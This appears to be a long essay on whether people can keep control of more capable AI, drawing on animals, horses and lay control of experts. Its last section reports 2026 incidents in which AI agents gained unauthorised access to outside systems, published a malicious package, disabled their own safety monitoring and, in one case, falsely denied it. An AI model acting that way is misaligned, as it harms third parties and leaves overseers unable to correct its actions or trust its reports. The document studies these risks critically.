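Citizens of Norway and Botswana kept their influence over the future, while Gulf citizens never had much. English labourers had almost none at the time of enclosure, and most farm workers could not vote until 1884. They gained influence while employers and armies still needed them, as Tilly's account would predict. None of these cases shows whether citizens can keep their influence for long once they are no longer needed.

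## Other species under human dominance

The peoples in these histories differed in weapons, organisation and immunity to disease, but hardly at all in what their children could learn. Cortés could talk to Moctezuma through interpreters, and a samurai's son could go to the same school as a merchant's. A superintelligence would differ from people far more, so some writers prefer to look at how animals have fared under humans, as Russell did with the gorilla problem. The gap in ability between humans and animals is a closer match, but animals lack the language, property and law that people would have when dealing with a superintelligence.

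### Apes, extinctions and the weight of mammals

By most estimates, there are fewer than a million great apes and more than eight billion people. The International Union for Conservation of Nature classes every great ape species as endangered or critically endangered. Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015. The population of Grauer's gorilla, which lives only in eastern Congo, fell from about 17,000 in the 1990s to about 6,800 in a 2021 estimate. Companies cleared forest for palm oil and timber, and hunters and miners followed the new roads, though hardly anyone wanted the apes to decline.

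The largest mammals suffered their worst losses much earlier. The data researcher Hannah Ritchie (2021) estimates that more than 178 species died out in a wave of extinctions that ended about 10,000 years ago. Australia lost nearly nine-tenths of its groups of large mammals and South America about four-fifths. Africa, where animals had evolved alongside people, lost about a fifth. Researchers still disagree about how much a changing climate contributed. Climate is a poor explanation for the extinctions in New Zealand, where people arrived around 1300 and all nine species of moa, a giant flightless bird, were gone within about two centuries.

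Counts of extinct species miss declines in the species that survive, so ecologists also compare total weights. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated that people made up 36% of the weight of all mammals, livestock 60% and wild mammals 4%. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) gives nearly the same shares using newer data, with pets counted alongside livestock. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their animals together. The total for wild mammals has since fallen by more than half, while the total for people and domesticated mammals has risen to about 1,100 million tonnes. The total weight of sea mammals fell by about 70%, although only about 2% of their species died out.

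The figures for wild animals are rough. Another method gave 55 million tonnes for just 158 land species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) rejected that estimate in *Reply to Santini et al* because it implied far more animals than specialists think exist. Even so, Our World in Data expects the wild share to stay well below 10% under any reasonable assumptions.

Under human dominance, the total weight of land mammals has grown to about nine times what it was 100,000 years ago, and cattle alone account for 38% of the weight of all mammals. Measured by population, cattle and chickens are among the most successful animals in history. Yet farmers usually slaughter a meat chicken at six or seven weeks, when it could live for years.

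### What happened to the Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. The two groups interbred, mostly between about 50,000 and 43,000 years ago, according to genetic studies published in 2024. Most people with ancestry from outside Africa get 1 to 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, and there are so many of these people that more Neanderthal DNA exists today than when Neanderthals were alive.

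Nobody knows why the Neanderthals died out. Modern humans may have taken the best hunting grounds or absorbed some Neanderthal groups. Neanderthals also lived in small, scattered bands, and simulations suggest that inbreeding and bad luck could have wiped out such a small population even without competition from modern humans. Neanderthals made glue from birch bark, probably buried some of their dead and had brains as large as ours, so the gap in ability between them and modern humans may have been small. Their disappearance is therefore weak evidence about what a much more capable group does to a less capable one.

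### The horse before and after the tractor

The horse is a better-documented case, and at first horses did well. In eighteenth-century England a horse could pull about 50 times as much cargo on a canal as in a cart, and some observers expected canals to put horses out of work. But cheaper transport meant more goods to move, so demand for horses held up. After the railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches on the route fell from 29 in 1830 to one in 1833, but passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In the United States, horse numbers grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, according to an essay by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee quoted in Fabius Maximus' *Lessons for us about AI from the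 horse apocalypse* (2017). Horse numbers kept growing for half a century after Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would keep people much as people keep horses.

Unlike the canal and the railway, the petrol engine could eventually do nearly everything a horse did. Horse numbers fell first in cities and mines, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. On farms, the number of horses and mules peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. The table combines animal counts from Kilby (2007), *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, with estimates of pulling power from Olmstead and Rhode (2001), *Reshaping the Landscape*.

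| Year | US horses and mules (millions) | Tractors' share of pulling power on farms |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.1 | 97% |

Many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor and stopped breeding replacements. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports that only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940 went to slaughter for animal food, though the share had reached about 49% by 1956. Two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules in 1956 did so on fewer than ten days a year.

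Horses lost most of the cropland that had fed them. A farm horse ate the produce of about three acres a year, and Olmstead and Rhode calculate that feeding American horses and mules took 93 million acres in 1915, about a quarter of all harvested cropland. By 1960 they needed only 5 million acres, and farmers used the rest to grow food and fibre for people.

Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at the Hoover Institution, bases his argument about AI on this land. People liked horses, he points out, but not enough to give up tens of millions of acres to feed them forever. A superintelligence with its own goals would face the same choice over land and energy that people need, and it could leave them too little without any ill will. Lowenstein also argues that neither trade nor competition among superintelligences is likely to prevent this.

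The history of the horse supports his argument about trade, since comparative advantage did not save it. Cheaper food did not help enough either. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but a horse still needed a stable, a vet and hours of the farmer's time. Readers of *Learning (more) from horse employment history* added that horses may also have become less productive, because engineers rebuilt the roads for cars and left nowhere to tie up a horse. People could similarly become less productive if most of their colleagues were machines that worked much faster with each other than with people.

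Competition between superintelligences could protect people only while at least one of them wanted what people had to offer. If several did, people might leave a harsh one for a gentler one, so each would have a reason to treat them well. Horses are a poor test of this idea because they could not leave their owners. But once nobody wanted horses' work, competition between farmers made things worse for them, because a farmer who kept a team out of loyalty bore costs that a neighbour with a tractor did not.

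### People own property, vote and negotiate

The obvious objection to comparing people with horses is that people can own property and defend their interests. Horses were themselves property, so the gain from replacing them went to their owners. If each horse had owned its three acres, it could have collected rent on them after tractors took over its work. People can also foresee their replacement, strike and vote for a tax on the machines, none of which horses could do.

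This difference weakens any prediction that people's numbers will fall as horses' did, but how much depends on who enforces the property titles and counts the votes. Chimpanzees defend territories, remember favours and recognise their relatives, but humans never became part of that system, and logging companies ignore chimpanzee borders. It is encouraging that AI systems start inside human law and language, but they would have to stay there even after people could no longer force them to.

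In another reply, *What About The Horses?*, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) defends his earlier claim that AI will not make human labour worthless. Horses' labour never became worthless either, since a horse could pull a plough as well in 1950 as in 1910, but it was no longer worth the cost of keeping the horse.

### Affection, usefulness or cheapness

Some animals do well under human rule. The world has perhaps a billion dogs, which together weigh about as much as all wild land mammals. Horse numbers recovered once Americans began keeping horses for pleasure. The American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* counted 6.65 million in 2023, at least double the 1960 count, although that count missed many riding horses.

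Affection clearly matters here, since nobody needs 6.65 million horses, but it protects an animal only until people find something they like more. It favoured the animals that people enjoyed. Thoroughbred breeders registered about 2,000 foals a year in the 1920s and more than 50,000 by the late 1980s, while mules, which few people rode for fun, dwindled. Tastes then changed, and the American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024) estimates about 17,300 Thoroughbred foals for 2022. According to *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* on the website If Anyone Builds It, fewer horses would have survived if people could have bought artificial ones that were cheaper and more fun to ride.

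Affection for animals also gives way to concerns about cost. In 1971 Congress protected the wild horses that roam federal land in the West. The government removed surplus animals from the range and kept those it could not find homes for until they died. By 2005 this took about half of the programme's $39.6 million budget. According to Kilby, a law passed in December 2004 to save money allowed officials to sell such horses without restrictions. Public anger later led Congress to block sales for slaughter, which restored some of the horses' protection.

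People's affection for a species can protect it better when the species is also useful to them. The Virunga mountains in central Africa had about 250 mountain gorillas in the early 1980s, and a survey in 2015–2016 found about 600. Guards and vets deserve much of the credit, and tourists help to pay for them. Rwanda charges a foreign visitor $1,500 for an hour with the gorillas. The park is also small, so protecting it takes relatively little farmland from the region. Commercial whaling was banned worldwide in 1986, long after petroleum and vegetable oils had replaced whale oil for most uses.

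Laws against cruelty follow a similar pattern, with the weakest protection where it would cost the most. The main American animal welfare law does not cover animals raised for food, and federal rules on humane slaughter leave out chickens, by far the most numerous farm animals. However, the European Union banned the barest cages for laying hens in 2012, and Californians voted in 2018 for rules that they knew could raise the price of eggs and pork. These cases show that a stronger party will sometimes accept a moderate cost for the sake of a weaker one that has no leverage, which is the most hopeful fact in the record of animals.

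### If ants had designed human beings

No animal designed or trained human beings, and dogs gained human affection by luck. People do design and train AI systems, so they will not have to rely on such luck if they can make those systems care about human welfare from the start.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer tests how much this advantage would help. He imagines that ants had somehow got humans to do what ants want, as ants understand it, and describes the results in seven short "memoirs". He acknowledges that humans would have created the AI that serves them, whereas ants did not create humans. He is interested in what the ants should have asked for, assuming they would get it.

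In the first memoir, humans build bridges for ant colonies and spear anteaters. They have never studied disease, so when an infection kills the ants, they can only keep building bridges. In the second, humans get such satisfaction from killing anteaters that they farm the animals, release them next to the nests and spear them at the last moment. In later memoirs, humans understand the fungus that is destroying the colonies, but some may only give advice, which the ants cannot follow, and others may do only things that an ant would recognise, which rules out a fungicide. In the sixth, humans treat the Ant Hill as sacred and fill the galaxy with laboratories to defend it, while the ants stay on Earth and never learn what a planet is. In the last, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and sends some of them off at nearly the speed of light.

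If ants had servants smarter than themselves, tight instructions would leave the ants to die of things the servants could have cured, while loose ones would let the servants create a world the ants couldn't judge. Something similar happened to horses. In 1915 a farm magazine promised that the tractor would "take away the heavy burdens" from the horse's shoulder, and tractors did take over that work.

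Conitzer considers whether people are really in the ants' position, since language and culture might let them understand, with effort and help, what a superintelligence had discovered. He doubts that anyone can be confident of this, and suggests that quantum physics may already lie near the limit of human understanding. But people, unlike ants, can often judge a result without understanding the method. A parent who could never design a vaccine can see that children have stopped dying of measles. People would lose this advantage where the results were slow or hidden, or where the machines changed what people wanted.

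Well-designed AI systems might also drift away from human aims. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people have to keep correcting AI systems to hold them to human aims. As the number of systems grows, each receives less correction. If the systems can also multiply without human help, and faster than people do, alignment disappears and the human population eventually falls to zero. The same can happen if correction benefits everyone but burdens only those who do it, because everyone is then tempted to leave it to others. The result depends on the model's assumptions, and people might use some AI systems to correct others. Still, the model shows why having made a machine may not be enough to keep it aligned with human aims.

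### How animals fared on the four outcomes

Whether a species survived depended mostly on whether people wanted the animal or its land. Cattle multiplied, while many large wild mammals died out and apes are now endangered. The number of horses fell by almost 90% in about forty years, though no one was trying to get rid of them.

How well animals live under human dominance does not correspond to how numerous their species is. Many pets eat better and live longer than their wild relatives. Gorillas are rare, but one in a well-guarded park may live much as its ancestors did. Farm animals are far more numerous, yet most live short, confined lives.

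Animals have almost no legal standing. Laws forbid people to treat them in certain ways, but only people can enforce those laws. In 2022 New York's highest court refused to consider whether a zoo was unlawfully detaining an elephant called Happy, because it held that the right to challenge detention belongs to human beings.

Apart from the Neanderthals, who still contribute to human biology, none of these species has deliberately helped shape human society. Even a cherished dog does not choose where it lives, whether it breeds or when a vet ends its life.

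## Cases in which less capable people keep control

Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that a baby's control over its mother is "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, as Rogelberg reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (2025). Hinton expects any capable AI agent to try to stay alive and gain more control, so he does not think people should try to dominate it. He wants developers to give AI systems "maternal instincts" instead. He argues that a system that cared for people as a mother does would not want to lose the instinct, because it would not want people to die.

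That argument works only if developers get the instinct right from the start. A system with a slightly wrong idea of what is good for people would protect that idea just as firmly. Human mothers' instincts evolved over millions of years, and nobody has shown how to build a reliable equivalent.

A baby also has less control than Hinton's wording implies. It can get its mother to feed it at night, but she decides where it lives and which vaccines it has, and it cannot replace her. It is safe mainly because she loves it, and partly because relatives, doctors and courts can step in if she neglects it. Most babies grow up and take charge of their own lives, whereas people might depend on a superintelligence forever. Hinton's proposal might lead the machine to treat people well, but it would not let them correct or dismiss it.

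### Voters, shareholders and patients

Adults who know less sometimes overrule adults who know more. Voters remove ministers, shareholders remove chief executives, elected governments dismiss generals, and patients refuse operations that their surgeons recommend.

Voters can keep control of politicians who are more capable than they are. Party platforms are not complete, enforceable contracts, as Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, a study of Swedish politics. But voters can judge a party by its results. A parent, for example, can notice that a school is getting worse without understanding its budget. Voters can then vote the party out, and in Sweden they often do. Left-wing parties governed 31% of municipalities in 1991, 73% in 1998 and 41% in 2006.

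Swedish voters also have experts on their side. The opposition in a municipality usually appoints a vice mayor, who in most places gets a part-time salary, so the public pays someone with a strong reason to look for the mayor's mistakes. Most councillors keep their ordinary jobs, and they are affected by how well they run the local schools and care homes. Their fathers had almost the same spread of incomes as the population as a whole.

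Shareholders rely more on law. They elect a board that can dismiss the chief executive, and the company has to publish accounts that an outside auditor has checked. Many companies also pay executives partly in shares, so that they lose money when the owners do. These safeguards failed at Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, which gave it a strong reason to keep Enron's managers happy. Jim Chanos, an investor who had bet that Enron's shares would fall, gave one of the early warnings.

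A patient can refuse treatment, ask for a second opinion or sue, and a medical regulator can take away a doctor's licence. The British doctor Harold Shipman nevertheless murdered at least 215 patients over 23 years, according to a public inquiry. In March 1998 a doctor from a neighbouring practice reported the number of deaths among Shipman's patients, but the police found nothing, and he killed three more people. He was caught after he forged a will in a victim's name. The victim's daughter, a solicitor, knew much less about medicine than Shipman did, but she knew enough about wills and about her mother to doubt that the will was genuine.

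Experts take advantage of lay people in smaller ways too. Erin Johnson and Marit Rehavi found in 2016 that American mothers who were themselves doctors were about 10% less likely to have a caesarean than comparable mothers. Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson found in 2008 that estate agents sold their own houses for about 4% more than their clients' houses, after leaving them on the market longer. The clients still had the right to decide, but they relied on what the expert told them.

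All these safeguards depend on other people who are about as capable as the expert. A patient who distrusts one surgeon can ask another, and an investor can read accounts that an executive would rather hide. If no person could follow a machine's reasoning, people would need a second opinion from another machine, and some reason to believe that the two were not making the same mistake or working together.

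### How large the gap in ability is

Sweden has unusually good data on how much more able these experts are. About nine in ten Swedish men born between 1951 and 1980 took a reasoning test when they enlisted for military service, usually at 18, and the army scored it from 1 to 9. Dal Bó and colleagues matched the results to later careers. The last column of the table converts their averages to the IQ scale, on which one standard deviation is 15 points.

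| Group | Average score | Lead over the average man, in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 5.1 | – |
| Municipal councillors | 6.0 | 7 |
| Mayors | 6.4 | 10 |
| Members of parliament | 6.7 | 13 |
| Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees | 6.7 | 13 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 13 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 18 |

The largest gap, 18 points, is between doctors and the average man. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about one man in nine scores higher than the average doctor, and about one in five higher than the average member of parliament. Only men took the test, which measured their aptitude at 18, not what they learned afterwards. Doctors had about 17 years of schooling, against fewer than 12 for the average adult, so the gap in medical knowledge is far wider than the gap in ability. But a bright patient could have gone to medical school, and many patients have a relative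 who did.

Laypeople have therefore been good at keeping control of experts who are moderately more capable than they are, when many outsiders can check the work. There are no cases to show whether they could control an expert who is far more capable than everyone else. The gap between a mother and her baby is much larger than the gap between an expert and a client, but the baby doesn't really control the mother.

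### Does intelligence bring power?

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, questions whether a wider gap in intelligence would matter as much as people assume. He starts from a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. By that definition, he points out, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, and physicists, for example, do not run the world. Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make many people work together. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate. Patel accepts that an AI system could seek power but doubts that training it to write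 better code brings it much closer to having power.

He suggests that extreme power may be even less closely related to this kind of intelligence than to height. Swedish data allow a rough test. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used the same army records to study 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom became chief executives. The median head of a large company scored higher than 83% of men on reasoning, was taller than 74%, and scored higher than 92% on an interview that assessed qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The interview carried 58% of the weight in predicting who would become a chief executive, reasoning 31% and height 12%. An extra centimetre of height helped about as much as 0.9 IQ points.

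Reasoning therefore mattered more than height, at least in business. But the study supports Patel's broader point that ability does not determine who gets power. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of the three traits than the median head of a large company. Among these men, lower managers outnumbered heads of large companies by more than 100 to one. The traits explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large companies received.

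Patel does not conclude that people will stay in charge. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary capitalist means, without any single AI system outwitting humanity. This is economic overtaking, the process by which industrialists displaced landowners. Customers would choose the cheaper product, and the authority and trust that Patel considers decisive would gradually pass to the firms selling it.

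### Small differences between people, large ones between groups

Stalin and the physicists may also be poor evidence about machines, because people differ so little in ability. Nearly all professional basketball players are tall, so height is a poor predictor of which of them will score most, but a team of people of average height would lose to them badly. Luck, ambition and charm can easily decide who leads among people of broadly similar ability, but that does not mean they would decide a contest between people and something far more capable.

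AI systems may also need less trust from others than a human leader does. Stalin needed officials and police who would obey him, but an AI system could staff an organisation with copies of itself, which could do much of the work that a human ruler has to persuade others to do. One contributor to the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* estimates that each copy would take seconds or minutes to make. The copies might repeat one another's mistakes, and they would still need computers, bank accounts and legal permission, which people control at present.

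*National IQ and National Productivity*, by the economist Garett Jones (2011), offers evidence that ability matters more for groups than for individuals. Jones reports that within a country, a person who scores 15 IQ points higher earns about 15% more, while between countries, a 15-point higher average score goes with 150% higher output per worker. He proposes four reasons: people with higher scores tend to save more, they cooperate more in experiments, they are more likely to support policies that favour trade and markets, and they can run production processes in which one mistake ruins the product.

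Small differences in reliability can lead to large differences in output when a task has many steps. Suppose a product takes 20 steps and is worthless if any step goes wrong. Workers who get each step right 99% of the time will successfully finish 82% of the products (0.99²⁰). Workers who get each step right 95% of the time will finish only 36% (0.95²⁰), less than half as many.

Jones's figures for whole countries are much weaker than this reasoning. Most come from the psychologist Richard Lynn, and some are based on whatever classrooms a researcher happened to test. Prosperity also raises scores. Jones cites evidence that lead, iodine deficiency and poor schooling lower them, and scores in developed countries have risen by two or three points a decade. North and South Korea were one country until 1945, and the South now produces many times as much per person, a difference that has far more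 to do with government than with ability. Comparing countries therefore cannot show how much a more capable population of machines would produce. Still, machines that worked together reliably could plausibly have a much larger advantage as a group than any one of them had alone.

The writer David Chapman uses human prehistory to question the link between intelligence and power. In *Better without AI*, quoted in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, he argues that for hundreds of thousands of years people were no more powerful than chimpanzees. In his account, powerful technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because of culture rather than because people were born cleverer, and the same was almost certainly true of the Industrial Revolution.

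Chapman's dates are too late, because hunters had spread across most of the world and had probably helped wipe out many of the largest mammals before anyone farmed. But he is right about culture. Other contributors to the discussion cite the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who describes European explorers dying where local people knew how to survive, and small, isolated groups that forgot how to make boats. A brilliant machine with no tools and nobody to learn from might achieve little, like a brilliant person alone in a forest.

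AI systems do not start in that position, since developers train them on much of what people have written. One contributor argues that they still could not surpass people as people surpassed chimpanzees, because a species either accumulates knowledge or does not, and machines could only accumulate it faster. But speed alone might be enough. Another contributor imagines being awake for only one day a month while everyone else carries on, and expects to feel overwhelmed after a few such days. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that even groups of people depend on brains with tight limits on size, energy and speed of communication, and that machines could exceed those limits.

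### Keeping capable machines weak

If power and capability are separate, people might let machines become very capable without letting them become powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) build much of their case in *AI as Normal Technology* on this distinction. The two computer scientists compare AI to electricity and the internet, and think the idea of superintelligence stops making sense once one separates what a system can do from the power it has over the world. They argue that people are powerful because of their tools, and that AI is another tool that makes people more capable. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. For example, a program that can rewrite its own code still cannot give itself a licence to practise medicine.

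*AI as Normal Technology* lists methods of control that resemble the ones lay people use on experts. They include auditing, monitoring and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires, much as a bank does not give every clerk the key to the vault. They also include circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a set limit. This gives them an advantage over a human supervisor, whom a system might persuade to wait. Narayanan and Kapoor think this kind of control does not look especially hard and needs no scientific breakthrough.

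They also doubt that machines will far surpass people at everything. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think forecasting differs from chess because huge amounts of computation add little to it, so a trained team with simple tools can already achieve almost all the possible accuracy.

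The external limits could hold even if machines became much better than people at most tasks, but only while people chose to keep them. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* describes an interview in which Narayanan imagined chief executives handing most or all of their big decisions to AI systems. An executive who always took the machine's advice would keep only the legal right to refuse it, as the last Merovingian kings kept only their title. Patients usually do what their doctor recommends too, but they can tell whether they are getting better, and they can find another doctor. Executives would need similar ways to judge the advice and replace the system, and rivals who did without them might move faster. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, and the part about people keeping these limits is mostly prescription.

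### How people fared with more capable experts

Dependence on more capable people has saved an enormous number of lives. Around 1800, more than four in ten children died before the age of five. Mothers presumably loved their children as much then as they do today, and their affection kept some of them alive. But the figure has since fallen to about 4%, largely because people who knew more than the mothers did provided vaccines, clean water and better food.

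Lay people have generally grown richer by using experts, even though some surgeons perform unnecessary operations and some real estate agents sell clients' houses for too little. They have lost the most when they could not see what the experts were doing. At Enron, for example, thousands of employees lost retirement savings they had invested in the company's shares.

Voters, shareholders and adult patients have strong legal rights, including the right to sue or dismiss the experts who act for them. Judges can enforce these rights without being cleverer than the experts, because the police will obey the court. Babies have rights too, but they depend on adults to enforce them.

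Voters have changed the direction of countries against expert advice, as British voters did in 2016 when they chose to leave the European Union. Patients have less influence over the future of medicine, because each can refuse a drug but companies and scientists decide which drugs to develop.

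## What current AI systems show about delegation and obedience

A ruler who delegates may hand over so much power that he cannot take it back, and his servant may exceed his authority. People who use AI face both risks, and since 2025 there has been direct evidence about each, most of it from the AI companies' own records.

### Work that companies hand to AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. AI developers are among the heaviest users of agents, so their offices show delegation at an advanced stage. In mid-August 2026, the research staff at OpenAI used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as more than three days of research output for each human day, but the company was measuring the agents' effort, which can fail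 to produce anything useful.

OpenAI's agents finish just under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers give them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Researchers presumably delegate tasks they expect an agent to manage, so the success rate across all research work would probably be lower.

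These failures help keep people in charge, because a researcher whose agent fails half the time has to check everything it does. If the agent failed once in a thousand tasks, the researcher would almost never find a mistake by checking, and colleagues who didn't check would get more done. Human control could therefore weaken as agents improve, even if nobody changed the rules.

At Google, AI writes 75% of new code and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. The share was 25% in October 2024. But Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also concludes that people remain involved even where AI has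 automated parts of the research.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times in November that using AI to help build its successors had been a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress. He also promised that people would keep overseeing the process, as Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that agents already control part of the computing power used to develop new models. If so, Google has delegated control of a resource as well as tasks, which is a bigger step. The Frankish mayors of the palace, for example, became dangerous to their kings once they controlled the royal estates.

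### Advice that people follow

Individuals can also give up decisions to AI one conversation at a time. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. It calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, or their value judgments and actions do not reflect their own values. This is narrower than gradual disempowerment, since someone can think clearly and still have no influence over the economy or the state.

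A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest, from none to severe, for three dangers: that Claude would distort the user's view of reality, make moral judgments for the user, or take over the user's personal decisions. A severe rating was most common for distorting reality, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for the other two dangers were between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000.

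The rates were much higher when people discussed their own lives. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate rating for one of the dangers, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. In conversations of 50 to 100 exchanges or more, some users asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner, sent them with little or no change, and came back for the next message. A few later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted and made remarks such as "it wasn't me".

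Most of these ratings describe only a potential for harm. In 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720), Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% (roughly 270), signs that a user had acted against their own values. They regard these figures as minimums because users who regret following a chatbot's advice seldom return to tell it. At the rates they found, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality.

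The ratings are fairly rough. Claude was judging Claude, and two of the four authors work for Anthropic. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so this still allows a good deal of disagreement.

The most worrying result is that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations rated moderate or severe. Companies use such approval to train their models, so they could end up rewarding advice that weakens people's judgment. Conversations with these ratings also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the kind of user who leaves feedback may simply have changed.

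### AI in government decisions

Governments rarely publish figures like OpenAI's, so the evidence on official decisions is mostly single cases. Sharma and colleagues mention signs that British MPs use chatbots to help write speeches. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked AI services for a second opinion.

Albania went further in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister and promised it would make public contracts free of corruption. But the president's decree made Rama himself responsible for the system. In December a court ordered house arrest for the head of the state agency that had developed Diella, while prosecutors investigated suspected rigging of contracts. An AI minister may not change who has power if officials control its software.

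An older Australian case shows how long a government can take to correct an automated system. From the mid-2010s, a scheme known as Robodebt compared welfare payments with averaged yearly income, and the government wrongly demanded money from more than 400,000 people. The program did only simple arithmetic. Much of the harm arose because the government had removed the staff who used to check each case and required recipients to prove the calculation wrong. It abandoned the method and repaid the money only after several years of complaints and a court challenge.

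### Agents that exceeded their instructions

AI agents often break small rules. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents attempted studies that human researchers had already done. It reports that the agents ignored explicit limits on paper length and exploration time, as well as rules on how often to seek a review. Nobody was harmed, but a system that forgets or overrides a page limit may do the same with a more important one.

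Most of the more serious cases of 2026 came from cybersecurity tests. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. It later found a fourth incident, from January. In each incident, Anthropic had given a model a hacking exercise and told it that it had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The models were running without the safeguards Anthropic adds to released versions. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

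Anthropic at first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept describing the internet as a simulation. It changed its mind in September, after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model wrote more often that it might do harm, but it mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued the task recklessly. It also conceded that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's own account of its beliefs.

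Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It went ahead much less often in reruns with clues that it had no permission. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but it continued in most reruns.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had worked together, pursued goals of their own or tried to hide what they had done. That is reassuring, but the four incidents involved only seven runs. Even if models concealed their actions in a third of such runs, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the seven involved concealment (0.67⁷). Anthropic also searched 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious, but few of those transcripts would have put a model in the same position, so the search does not measure how often models would misbehave there. When Anthropic recreated the situation,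 Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models misbehaved about 30% of the time.

The mistaken internet connection does not explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one of its agents broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident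 "completely unacceptable".

On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" persistence with a task but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Even an agent that weakens monitoring only to finish its work leaves people less able to notice its next mistake, and a false denial makes the damage harder to repair.

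These agents were all more like an employee who breaks into a competitor's office because the boss asked for results than like the officers who killed Turanshah to save their own positions. If somebody discovers the break-in, such an employee is easier to correct than a conspirator.

### Withholding models, passing laws and making promises

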